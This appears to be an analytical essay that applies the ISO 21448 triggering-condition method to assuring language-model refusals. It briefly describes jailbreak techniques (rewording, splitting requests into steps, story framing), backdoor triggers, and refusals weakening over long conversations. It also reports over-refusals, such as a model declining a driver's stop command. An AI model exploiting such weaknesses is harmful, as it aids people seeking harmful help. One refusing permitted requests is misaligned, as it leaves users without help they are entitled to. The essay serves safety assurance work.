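# Applying the automotive method of triggering-condition analysis to the assurance of language model refusals

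## The automotive standard and the refusal problem

ISO 21448 is a road-vehicle standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by shortcomings in a system's specification or abilities rather than by the failure of a part. For example, a car can hit a pedestrian its software did not recognise even when its camera, computer and brakes all work as built. The standard describes how engineers can look for the circumstances that trigger such behaviour, reduce them, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

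Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have a similar problem. Developers train them to decline certain requests, such as for help making a chemical weapon, and add further checks around them. Sometimes the model helps anyway, even though nothing in it has malfunctioned. Because of this similarity, the automotive method might be used to structure an argument about how safe a model's refusals are.

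### What functional safety leaves out

Car makers already had a safety standard for electronics, the ISO 26262 series, which first appeared in 2011 and adapts a general industrial standard to road vehicles. Its second edition, which opens with ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), covers functional safety, meaning protection against hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The cause of a malfunction may be random, such as a worn-out component, or systematic, such as a programming error. Engineers work out which malfunctions could hurt someone, set safety goals, and build in measures to keep failures from violating those goals.

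All of this assumes a correct behaviour from which the faulty system departs. ISO 26262 does not cover whether that correct behaviour is itself safe. Its part on safety management states that the document "does not address the nominal performance of" electrical and electronic systems (ISO, 2018). *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, by McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) of the University of York, traces safety engineering back to the space and military projects of around 1950, when the worry was that something would break. Engineers then assumed that a system working as intended was safe, and the paper says that the car industry "had perhaps overlooked the issue".

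The assumption fails once a system has to interpret its surroundings. The current text of ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The sensor may be working properly and the software may have no bugs, so a search for faults finds nothing to repair. The brake instead has a functional insufficiency, which can be a gap in the specification, such as an incomplete rule for following distance in an adaptive cruise control, or a limit in performance, such as a radar's insufficient range. The triggering condition is the circumstance that activates the insufficiency, in this case whatever made the sign look like a vehicle.

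ISO separates systematic faults from insufficiencies because their remedies differ, though it acknowledges that an algorithm which confuses signs with cars could be described as having a systematic fault. Engineers repair a fault by restoring the behaviour they specified, but to address an insufficiency they may have to change the specification itself.

### From the 2019 specification to the second edition

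The first version, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), was a Publicly Available Specification, a lighter kind of ISO document than a full standard. It covered emergency braking and similar systems, along with driver assistance at levels 1 and 2 of the industry's 0-to-5 automation scale, where a human driver still supervises the car. Developers could consider it for higher levels, though they might need additional measures. It used the term "triggering events" where the later text uses "triggering conditions", and its sequence of activities ended at release.

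The full standard followed in June 2022. ISO extended the scope to all levels of driving automation, reworked the definitions to clarify how a hazard comes about, and added a clause on what happens after customers start using the function. A second edition is under way. The *Road vehicles* entry from DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of the project to 14 October 2025. According to ISO's listing, the new version of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* has been at stage 20.20, an early working-draft stage, since 3 July 2026 (publication is stage 60). The listing repeats the 2022 scope statement word for word, so for now the 2022 edition is the text to work from.

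Much of the standard's detail concerns radars and lane markings, but its underlying structure is a method of argument, which might carry over to another technology. In the 2019 version, only the short statements of objectives were binding, and a company could claim compliance by listing them and "providing an argument that the objectives have been achieved". The 2022 scope likewise begins by offering a "general argument framework".

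### The process in order

Clauses 5 to 13 set out the working process, which the emergency brake can illustrate. Engineers first specify the function and its design (Clause 5), including when the brake should act, which sensors feed it and what limits they already know about. They then identify hazards (Clause 6). The two obvious ones are failing to stop for a real obstacle and stopping hard for no reason with traffic close behind. Under the same clause, they set an acceptance criterion, the level of remaining risk that counts as reasonable. In ISO's example, the criterion is one accident per given number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics.

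In Clause 7, the analytical centre of the standard, engineers look for insufficiencies in the sensors, planning algorithms and actuators, and for the conditions that would trigger them, including foreseeable misuse such as a driver switching on a highway function in a city. They then estimate whether the system's response to each condition is acceptable. The standard describes what this step should deliver in more detail than how to do it well. Wan's (2025) master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, starts from the observation that no mature method yet exists for identifying triggering conditions systematically, so a field that borrows the procedure should not expect a finished technique.

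If the response is not acceptable, engineers modify the function (Clause 8). They can improve the system, restrict where or when it operates, hand control back to the driver, or make misuse harder. Any of these changes the specification, so engineers have to start the process again. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes the process as iterative, with engineers modifying the function for as long as they assess the risk to be above the acceptable level.

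The next three clauses cover testing. Engineers define a testing strategy (Clause 9), including validation targets, which are measurable results that support the claim that the acceptance criterion is met. One of ISO's examples is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Engineers then evaluate known scenarios (Clause 10), testing sensing, planning and actuation separately as well as the assembled system. Next they evaluate unknown scenarios (Clause 11), using long road tests and simulation because nobody has a list of these scenarios. Clause 12 covers reviewing the evidence and recommending for or against release. Under Clause 13, the manufacturer monitors for incidents in the field, evaluates them and resolves them.

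*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) makes a criticism of this sequence that is also relevant to language models. It acknowledges that the standard expects repeated experiment, but objects that the standard still presumes developers can write a complete enough specification before deployment. The operation clause only partly answers this objection, because the release decision comes before operation and depends on the specification as it stands at that time.

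### The four scenario areas

The standard's separate treatment of known and unknown scenarios is based on how it classifies them. It defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes over a period of time. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes how the standard sorts scenarios into four numbered areas, according to whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether they are known. The right-hand column below adds examples for the emergency brake.

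| Area | Scenario | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, safe | A stationary car in daylight, for which the brake reliably acts |
| 2 | Known, unsafe | A type of overhead sign that test drivers have seen the system take for a car |
| 3 | Unknown, unsafe | An object or combination of conditions that nobody has tried and that the system misreads |
| 4 | Unknown, safe | An untried situation that the system would handle correctly |

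"Known" here means known to the developers, so a scenario can change area without any change to the car. A test that exposes a new failure moves the scenario from Area 3 to Area 2, and a modification that fixes the failure moves it to Area 1. The aim of the process is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) gives a concrete example of the first move. Its software generates spatial layouts with features such as clutter or a narrow passage, runs an autonomous navigation system through each in a simulator, and flags an Area 3 scenario whenever the system crosses a safety boundary. Flagging a scenario also takes it out of Area 3, because the developers now know about it.

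Areas 2 and 3 require different evidence. Developers can list the contents of Area 2 and retest every item after a fix. Because they cannot do this for Area 3, they can at best argue, from how they searched and how much they tested, that what remains there is small enough. The 2019 specification reflected this difference by using verification mainly to address Area 2 and validation mainly to address Area 3.

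### How a language model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, which gives it broad abilities but no settled disposition to withhold any of them. They add such dispositions through further training, and *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate examples of the behaviour they want, including refusals to give bomb-making instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. In a variant, another AI system makes the comparisons, guided by written principles.

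Developers seldom rely on this training alone. They can also use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to check the user's request before the model answers and the answer while the model is writing it. Some classifiers are language models given a short instruction to judge whether a text is harmful. Others are models trained for the task, and others are small "probes" that read the main model's internal activity and add almost no delay. When a classifier flags a problem, the system can block or alter the answer, end the session, or pass the case to a human reviewer. At the account level, the provider can verify users' identities, open sensitive capabilities only to approved users, and ban those who abuse the service.

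Each of these layers is a safeguard, and any of them can cause a refusal. It makes little difference to the user whether the model wrote the apology or a classifier cut the answer short, but it matters a good deal for assurance. Because the refusal can come from any layer, assurance has to examine the whole system, much as automotive safety has to be shown for the whole vehicle rather than just its camera.

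Harmlessness, the broader property that the safeguards serve, means that the system does not help bring about harm. Refusing is one way to achieve this, though a refusal is not always harmless. A model can also be harmless by giving general information without the dangerous step, or by steering a distressed person towards help.

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested four language models as interpreters of spoken commands to a car, giving each model thirty commands. At an intersection, the driver said "Stop here please". Three models issued the stop command, but GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. The paper presents this as proof that such failures exist and, with only one refusal as evidence, reasonably does not estimate how often they occur.

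That was an over-refusal, in which the model withholds help that it should give. The opposite error is a refusal failure, in which the model gives harmful help that its developers meant it to withhold. The emergency brake can fail in the same two ways, by braking for nothing or by not braking when it must, and an annex to the 2019 specification covers how to decide what rate of false alarms is acceptable. For refusals too, reducing one error tends to increase the other. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers who keep patching weaknesses can end up with a model that refuses ordinary medical questions.

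Many refusal failures involve a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past the safeguards. A request that the model first refused may succeed when someone rewords it, splits it into innocent-looking steps, or places it inside a story. Other failures can occur when a user who is not testing the system phrases a question in a way that the training did not cover.

### A failure without a fault

When a refusal fails, an engineer trained on ISO 26262 would find no fault. The hardware is sound, the software computes correctly, and the model's numerical weights are the ones training produced. According to the Frontier Model Forum, refusals fail because current safety training changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves its capabilities in place. The model therefore keeps its dangerous knowledge and reveals it when a prompt falls outside the learned pattern of refusal.

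Both kinds of functional insufficiency have a plausible counterpart in language model refusals. The specification has a gap if the developer's written policy does not cover some type of request. Performance is limited if the policy is clear but the model fails to recognise a forbidden request in unfamiliar wording. ISO's description of the standard's scope gives the comparison some support. It says such shortcomings are particularly relevant to machine learning, and it lists the insufficiencies of AI algorithms among the causes of hazard that the standard covers.

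Even within the car industry, opinions differ on how well the standard handles learned systems. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) finds the SOTIF model "well suited" to arguing about a trained model's performance across the scenarios in a given operating domain. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey, reports the view that neither functional safety nor SOTIF adequately addresses the particular challenges of AI. These judgements are compatible if the first is about the form of the argument and the second is about its content. ISO has also published a companion document on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, for use with the two older standards.

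The analogy also has obvious limits. A braking system causes harm directly, whereas harmful text usually causes none until a person acts on it. Unlike a car, a general-purpose model has very few stated conditions of use. Some people also trigger refusal failures deliberately, but ISO excludes attacks and deliberate abuse from the standard's scope.

### Safety cases, and the standing of the idea

The automotive process builds what safety engineers call a safety case. McDermid and colleagues define this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one stated use in one stated setting. In several industries, developers submit a safety case to a regulator before deployment. AI developers have begun to use safety cases too. According to the York researchers' summary, Google DeepMind's safety framework includes a level of protection at which a safety case must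 show that incidents will stay below a set number.

McDermid and colleagues also review a scheme that sorts an AI developer's possible arguments into four types. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy because it robustly behaves as intended, or that a credible AI adviser vouches for it. McDermid and colleagues remark that "there is an obvious analogy with SOTIF" for the trustworthiness argument, but they don't develop it. The analogy applies to only part of the assurance of refusals, which also depends on the control argument because classifiers and account checks help block harmful requests.

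They also note that traditional safety engineering may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours, while tests of language models report jailbreaks succeeding tens of percent of the time. They are right to doubt that these figures can be compared without knowing the context of use. The jailbreak figure is a success rate among attempts to break the system, and converting it into a failure rate over all operation requires knowing how often people make such attempts.

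As of December 2026, there appears to be no published application of ISO 21448 to the assurance of refusals. The closest practical work is the driving study by Feakins and colleagues, which applies the standard to language models that control a car. However, the study uses ISO 21448 to address slow responses and treats the refused stop command as a matter of value alignment, a topic it takes from ISO/PAS 8800. Other work that combines language models with the standard uses the models as tools. *DriveSOTIF* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses multimodal models to help automated vehicles handle perception risks, and the scenario generator described above helps test something other than the model itself.

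Adapting the automotive method to language model refusals means drawing on two literatures that seldom cite each other, one on automotive safety and one on language model safeguards, and the result can only be justified by its reasoning. ISO 21448 applies to electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles, so a developer could use its method to structure an assurance argument about refusals but could not claim conformity with the standard.

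## What counts as a triggering condition for a refusing model

When a model gives harmful help, the prompt just before it is usually too coarse to be the triggering condition as the standard uses the term. A triggering condition has a definite place in a causal chain, so an analyst has to work out the chain before deciding which feature of the conversation belongs there.

### The causal chain

ISO (2022) defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a reaction in the system, where the reaction contributes to hazardous behaviour. (The definition also covers a system's inability to prevent or detect some kinds of foreseeable misuse.)

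Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, use the example of an object detector that misses an obstacle. The detector's functional insufficiency is a detection rate that is too low. The triggering condition is whatever makes it miss this particular object, such as bad weather combined with an unusual shape. The detector then produces a wrong output, which ISO calls an output insufficiency. The hazardous behaviour is the car's resulting failure to brake, and the hazard is the potential for a collision. Harm follows only if the scenario also contains something to hit, such as a stopped vehicle in the lane, and nobody averts the crash in time.

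Harm requires both a functional insufficiency and a condition that triggers it. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) describes a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a view on curves. On a straight road, the car detects a slower vehicle ahead and brakes normally. On a curve, it detects the vehicle too late and runs into it. The insufficiency is the radar's narrow view, which is the same on both roads, and the triggering condition is the slower vehicle on the curve.

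One insufficiency can also have many triggering conditions. Conrad and Schildbach analysed software that plans a car's path on the motorway and found, among other insufficiencies, that the planner may fail to find any feasible path. A wrong-way driver, a reversing car, an object falling from a truck or a faster car cutting in can each activate this insufficiency. They therefore number conditions and insufficiencies separately. Numbering them separately would also suit refusals, where many different conversations may expose a single weakness.

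### Mapping the chain to a model

The table follows the missed obstacle link by link and gives a counterpart for each link in a system that is meant to refuse.

| Link | Car that misses an obstacle | Refusing model |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Rules for when and how hard to brake | The written behaviour policy |
| Insufficiency of specification | A required detection range too short for the roads in question | A type of request that the policy omits, or two rules that conflict |
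| Performance insufficiency | A detector that misses too many obstacles | A limited learned ability to recognise harm that the policy clearly covers |
| Triggering condition | Bad weather and an oddly shaped object | Features of the conversation that defeat recognition, such as its language or length |
| Output insufficiency | The detector reports a clear road | The model reads the request as harmless, or a classifier scores it too low |
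| Unsafe behaviour | The car does not brake | The system gives help that it should withhold |
| Hazard | Potential collision | The potential for someone to act on the help |
| Conditions for harm | A stopped vehicle in the lane | A person with the motive and the means |
| Lack of control | Nobody brakes or swerves in time | Nobody steps in, and the person does not reconsider |
| Harm | Injury | Injury to the user or to someone else |

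The specification row covers more than the published policy. ISO counts requirements that engineers derive from a specification as part of it, so the row would also include a developer's instructions to the people who rate answers and the rules for setting a classifier's threshold.

It is harder to locate an insufficiency inside a language model than inside a car. In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) divided a robot's emergency brake into sensing, interpretation, decision and actuation, and asked which part each condition would affect. A language model processes the request, assesses it and generates the answer in one network, so an analyst can't easily divide the model itself, though they can separate it from the classifiers around it.

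Their analysis is also a useful standard of precision. They define heavy snow as visibility below half a kilometre with more than 5 millimetres of precipitation an hour. They then explain that the snow reduces the laser sensors' range to less than the distance to the object, so the robot cannot stop in time. "A long conversation" is vague by comparison. A developer would have to specify how long, and how length weakens the refusal, before anyone could test the claim.

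### A carer's conversation

An invented case shows how the links fit together. A woman looks after her mother at home and asks a chatbot about her mother's medicines. She writes in a language that was rare in the developer's safety training. Her first messages are about timing and side effects, and the model answers them well. Over about forty messages, she mentions that she has stopped sleeping, that her brother no longer calls, and that her mother would be better off in a home. Near the end, she asks how much of one medicine would be dangerous. The model treats this as another question from a conscientious carer and gives a figure.

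If the policy plainly forbids giving this information to someone who may be considering suicide, the insufficiency is one of performance, because the model is poor at recognising distress when the signs are faint, far apart and in this language. The triggering condition is that combination of features, which her last question completes. The same question from a pharmacist in a new conversation would not have been a problem. In a note to its definition, ISO recognises that triggering can involve several conditions that come about gradually.

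The unsafe behaviour is the model's answer, and the hazard is that a person at risk now has information she could use to hurt herself. The medicines in the house are a condition for harm. Control is also weak because the only person present is the one in danger, whereas a driver-assistance system can rely on the driver to notice a mistake and brake.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes failures that resemble parts of this case. ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. The chatbot might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that went against its safeguards. OpenAI also found that some content got through because a classifier underestimated its severity.

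OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later work on requests that look ordinary by themselves but can mean something different after earlier signs of distress. In the company's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The announcement does not give the underlying rates, so readers cannot tell how many such conversations still go wrong. OpenAI also added short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to another, which implies that part of a triggering condition can lie outside the current conversation.

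In the carer's case, two safeguards would probably have to fail, since a classifier might have stopped the answer after the model wrote it. ISO calls a weakness in either safeguard a multiple-point functional insufficiency, meaning one that leads to unsafe behaviour only together with insufficiencies in other elements. Two layers give good protection if different conditions defeat them. If the developer trained both on the same few examples in the carer's language, a single condition may activate both insufficiencies, and the second layer then adds much less protection than its English test results suggest.

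### Gaps in the policy and limits of recognition

If the case is changed slightly, the insufficiency lies in the specification instead. Suppose one rule requires the model to give carers full safety information about medicines and to assume good intentions, while another forbids information that could assist self-harm. Neither rule addresses a carer who may be at risk herself. Even if the model detected every sign of distress, this policy would not specify how it should respond.

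Conrad and Schildbach found a gap of this kind in their motorway planner, which has no provision for a rescue lane. Drivers on congested German motorways must leave a lane free for ambulances and police, so a car could follow its planned path exactly and still block them. Better sensors would not help, because the planner lacks the rule.

Written policies for language models have similar gaps. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values and compared the answers of twelve models. They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, using three language models as judges. The judges found a problem with all five answers for 1.1% of a random sample of the requests, and for 5.1% of the requests on which the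 five models disagreed strongly.

Some of these failures came from contradictions in the document. The models had to assume the best intentions under one principle and restrict risky content under others, so no answer could fully comply when a request had both a research use and a dangerous one. Zhang and colleagues built the requests to provoke such conflicts, so the percentages don't indicate how often they arise in ordinary use. The study shows that the conflicts exist, and that disagreement between models trained on the same policy is an easy way to find them.

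A developer could use a similar comparison to sort individual failures, by giving several careful readers the policy and the failed conversation. If they agree on what the model should have done, the insufficiency is probably in the model's performance, and more training or a better classifier may fix it. If they cannot agree, the policy needs rewriting first.

The two kinds are less separate in a language model than in a car. Developers use written policies to produce the model's training signal, as Zhang and colleagues note, whereas a braking specification does not shape the radar. An ambiguous rule therefore leads to inconsistent training, which can later look like poor recognition. An analyst who finds a performance insufficiency should check whether the policy was clear at the time of training.

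### What a triggering condition is not

A triggering condition is the feature of the situation that makes the system fail, not the prompt itself. To find that feature, an analyst can change one thing at a time. If the carer's conversation becomes safe in English, the language matters. If it also becomes safe when the signs of distress all come in one message, their spacing matters too. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* uses the term more loosely and treats a whole simulated scenario as the triggering condition whenever running it violates a safety constraint. That works for logging test results, but for refusals it would make every failed transcript its own condition, and a list of known conditions would give no guidance about the next conversation.

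A software fault is a departure from the design. Suppose the developer designed a classifier to read the whole conversation, but a programming error cuts off everything except the last ten messages. The classifier misses the carer's earlier remarks because of a fault, and the remedy is to correct the code. If the developer chose the ten-message limit to save money, the limit is a functional insufficiency rather than a fault, and a conversation with its warning signs in the first thirty messages activates it.

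In AI security, a "trigger" is also the phrase that activates a backdoor. Someone who can tamper with a model's training data may plant a hidden association that makes the model comply whenever a chosen phrase appears. The phrase initiates unsafe behaviour, much as a triggering condition does, but an attacker created the weakness on purpose, and ISO leaves cybersecurity threats to another standard. A jailbreak differs from both the backdoor and the carer's case because nobody planted the weakness, but someone looks for the condition that activates it.

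A root cause explains why the insufficiency exists. In the carer's case, it might be that the developer collected few safety examples in her language. The root cause arises during development and the triggering condition during use, so they need different remedies. Collecting more examples addresses the root cause. Withdrawing the service in that language would only prevent the triggering condition, and everyone else who speaks the language would lose the service too.

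Misuse can be a triggering condition if it could initiate the unsafe behaviour. ISO calls this direct misuse and separates it from indirect misuse, which only makes the consequences harder to control or more severe. Using a general chatbot as a hospital dosing system would be direct misuse if the developer had excluded that use. Following a wrong answer without checking it, against the developer's advice, would be indirect misuse, because the system had already behaved unsafely. ISO's comparable example is a driver who falls asleep while supervising a highway assistant.

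### A car that was told to stop

The driving study by Feakins and colleagues shows that observing a single failure falls far short of identifying a triggering condition. They used Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes the driver's words with speech recognition software and uses a language model to choose one of several scripts to control the vehicle. They tested thirty commands, ten each for a highway, an intersection and a car park, recorded the delay, and compared each chosen script with the one a simple keyword rule would select.

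| Model | Mean delay (seconds) | Longest delay (seconds) | Agreement with keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 | 4.6 | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 (language model alone) | 105.1 | 19 of 30 |

A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 50 metres during the fastest model's average delay and almost 3 kilometres during the longest delay. Slow processing fits the standard well, since ISO lists limited calculation performance as an example of a performance insufficiency. The last column does not measure correctness. For "Please speed up", the keyword rule selected a change to the left lane, and all four models agreed.

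The triggering condition for GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal to stop is unclear. The transcription of "Stop here please" was accurate, and the same model chose the stop script at the same intersection when the driver said "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes". The refusal may have come from the wording, from the surrounding instructions or from chance, since language models can respond differently to the same input. To find out which, someone would have to repeat the sentence many times and then vary "here", "please" and the instructions separately.

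The system made the opposite error on the highway. The driver said "Slow down and move to the right lane", but in the Claude Opus 4.5 run the transcription was empty, and the system still chose to move to the left lane. The analyst can trace more of the chain in this case, from the failed transcription to a model that acted without an instruction. The model should have declined to act here, although declining was the error at the intersection, so neither refusing nor complying is a safe default for a model that controls a car.

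### Errors that build up over time

Czarnecki and Kuwajima object that the standard's causal model cannot adequately describe errors over time. A detector that misses an obstacle in one camera frame may cause no danger, because it can find the obstacle in the next frame and the car can brake a little harder. If the detector keeps missing it, eventually no braking is hard enough. They therefore add the hazardous error pattern, which describes how large the errors must be, and how they must be distributed over time, to cause unsafe behaviour.

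In the worked case, a car travels at 15 metres per second towards a stopped vehicle. Gentle braking stops it in 15 seconds, 5 metres short of the vehicle. The analysis divides the approach into 150 steps of a tenth of a second and lets the braking drop out in some of them. If it drops out in fewer than 19 steps, the interruptions cannot cause a collision, wherever they fall. Above that number, the timing matters. Two interruptions lasting 4 seconds in total led to an impact at 6 metres per second, but a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment could do the same.

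The turns of a conversation can serve as the time steps. The model did no immediate harm by missing the carer's distress in most of her messages, and it could have recovered at any later turn by asking how she was coping. The danger came from missing the signs repeatedly until she asked the critical question.

An average error rate can mislead here, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the hazardous pattern is three consecutive turns in which the model misses signs of distress, and a conversation has forty turns. If the chance of a miss is 16.25% at every turn, independently of the others, the model will miss 6.5 turns on average, and the chance of three misses in a row is about 13%. Now suppose the chance of a miss is 5% for the first thirty turns and 50% for the last ten, as it might be if safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer. The average is still 6.5 misses,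 but the chance of three in a row is about 51%.

The comparison with braking has a limit, because no later answer can remove the figure once the carer has read it. For dangerous information, one unsafe answer is enough, and the pattern over time describes the failures of recognition that led up to it. In other cases, the effects of the answers accumulate. OpenAI's 2025 post gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and feels invincible enough to drive around the clock. A single curious reply might do little, but a series of them could reinforce the user's belief.

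### Harm without an agreed measure

Everything above assumes that someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. This is simple for a missed obstacle, because the object was either there or not. But Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that only perception has a ground truth, an established fact to check the output against. A prediction of what other drivers will do has none, and engineers can judge a plan only by its quality or by how far it departs from the policy they want. Deciding whether to refuse involves all three tasks. The model has to perceive whether the carer is in distress, predict what she might do with the answer, and choose a response. Only the first can be checked against a fact, and the developer can seldom observe that fact.

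Judges often disagree about whether a model's choice complies with its specification. The three judge models used by Zhang and colleagues had the complete specification, yet their agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When a user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in modern slang and emojis, the model declined. One judge rated the refusal compliant because the request ran against the user's own interests. Another rated it a violation because the user was entitled to have the family's own text transformed.

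Developers can avoid the problem by defining the right answer themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that responses falling short of desired behaviour, as defined by the company's own taxonomies, became 65% to 80% less frequent across a range of mental health areas. This is a reasonable way to track progress, but it measures agreement with a policy, so it would not reveal a gap in the policy.

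The automotive standard also contains a value judgement, since ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". For cars, that judgement is mostly about how many collisions are tolerable, because nobody disputes that a collision is bad. For refusals, assessors must first judge whether the behaviour was unsafe at all. The method can still work for clear cases such as the carer's. For disputed cases, it is sensible to record an insufficiency of specification and settle the policy before counting failures.

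The same answer can also be safe for one reader and unsafe for another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers to health and finance questions from three leading models. A fourth model rated each answer on a seven-point safety scale, first for a generic user and then with a profile of a particular user. The answers averaged about 5 ("safe") without a profile, but the same answers fell to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. Kempermann and colleagues did not validate the ratings against human experts and were more confident in the direction of the effect than in its size.

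Whether the reader's vulnerability is a triggering condition depends on whether the model has any sign of it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima sort the conditions of a scenario by whether they affect the system's input and whether they affect the step from unsafe behaviour to harm. An obstacle's colour affects only the camera image, while road friction affects the outcome of a failure to brake without changing the image. They require a triggering condition to affect the input, so friction does not qualify for a camera-based system. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues use the term more widely and list heavy rain as a triggering condition because it makes the road slippery and lengthens the stopping distance.

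For language models the narrower usage seems better. If a carer mentions her despair, the input has changed, and better recognition could help her. If she says nothing about it, her case is like the slippery road, and training the model to recognise despair won't help because the conversation doesn't contain the information. The specification has to address her case, for example with a rule that the model asks about the user's situation before it answers certain questions. Even that may not be enough, because when Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal facts to users' questions, the answers were still rated lower for the actual user than for a generic one.

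## Where the model is meant to operate and what risk is acceptable

The automotive method requires a stated operating domain, meaning the conditions, users and uses for which the designers want the system to behave safely. Without one, engineers could test a million conversations and still not know what share of the relevant ones they had tried. They also couldn't say how often a triggering condition occurs, because a frequency can only be calculated over a defined set of uses.

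*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety method behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away from the road. Its simplified example of a domain covers jams on German motorways at up to 60 kilometres an hour, by day or night, with the doors closed and seat belts fastened. The system does not operate in rain or at construction sites. The definition also includes a plan for leaving the domain. When the jam clears, the system prompts the driver to take over, and if the driver does not respond, it stops the car in its lane.

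### A domain for a system that accepts any text

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) proposed defining such a domain for AI systems in general. Auditors mostly assess a model's general properties without asking where people will use it, and Khlaaf argues that a general model then has too many possible applications for anyone to evaluate its risk. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not a generic vehicle for every environment.

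Khlaaf's domain description has five headings: the application, the people involved, the route by which harm could arise (such as a chat interface or the training data), protected characteristics such as age and language, and the assets at stake. For a general model, developers would assess the risks of each intended use separately. The carer's conversation about her mother's medicines would fall under human health, with a member of the public as the end user and a language that needs its own tests. This makes the assessment more precise, but the work grows quickly. Khlaaf lists 17 sample applications and 19 protected characteristics, which make 323 combinations even without the type of user or the interface.

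One objection to defining an operating domain for a language model is that a general assistant accepts any text. A car in a motorway jam will rarely meet a cyclist, because motorways exclude cyclists. Nothing comparable stops a user from asking a homework helper about nerve agents. A written domain therefore limits what the developer claims about the model, but not the inputs it receives, unless something enforces the boundary.

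Developers can partly enforce the limits on where a model is meant to operate through how they deploy it. If a hospital gives a dosing assistant only to its pharmacists, the login restricts who can use it, and the hospital's records show which questions are common. But the model keeps all its other abilities, so it must still refuse questions outside that job, and those refusals can also fail.

A boundary can also depend on the user group. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes plans from October 2024 for access controls that tailor safeguards to the deployment and its expected users, with extra vetting for partners who need looser settings. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests sending cyberattack requests from unverified users to a less capable model. Clever wording does not defeat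 an identity check. But the METR arrangement must also recognise which requests concern cyberattacks, and METR acknowledges that users can get around refusal training and filters.

A boundary based on topic depends entirely on recognising the topic. The car in the BMW example can check its speed and its doors with simple sensors that have little to do with its ability to recognise a pedestrian. A model that must stay away from weapons chemistry has to recognise it, which is the same ability that fails when a refusal fails. Topics are therefore useful for organising the analysis, but a topic boundary can't count as independent protection. For a general assistant, the most workable arrangement is probably to assess each high-stakes use separately and make a weaker claim about everything else.

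### Severity, exposure and controllability

Within a domain, car engineers rate a hazard by its severity (how bad the injury would be), its exposure (how often the situation arises) and its controllability (whether the people involved can still prevent the harm). Werling and colleagues express these as quantities that multiply:

injury rate = rate of the situation × probability of unsafe behaviour × probability of a collision × probability of injury

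The first term corresponds to exposure, the third to controllability and the last to severity. The second is the one engineers can reduce by improving the system.

The same multiplication applies to the carer's case, here with invented numbers. Suppose that each month 2,000 people at risk of suicide ask a chatbot for a dangerous dose, and that it answers 1% of them. In half of the answered cases, nobody intervenes and the person does not reconsider, and 2% of that half end in serious injury. That gives 0.2 injuries a month, or 2.4 a year. Different remedies would reduce different factors. Better recognition lowers the 1%, while steering people towards a helpline might lower the share of cases in which nobody intervenes and the person does not reconsider.

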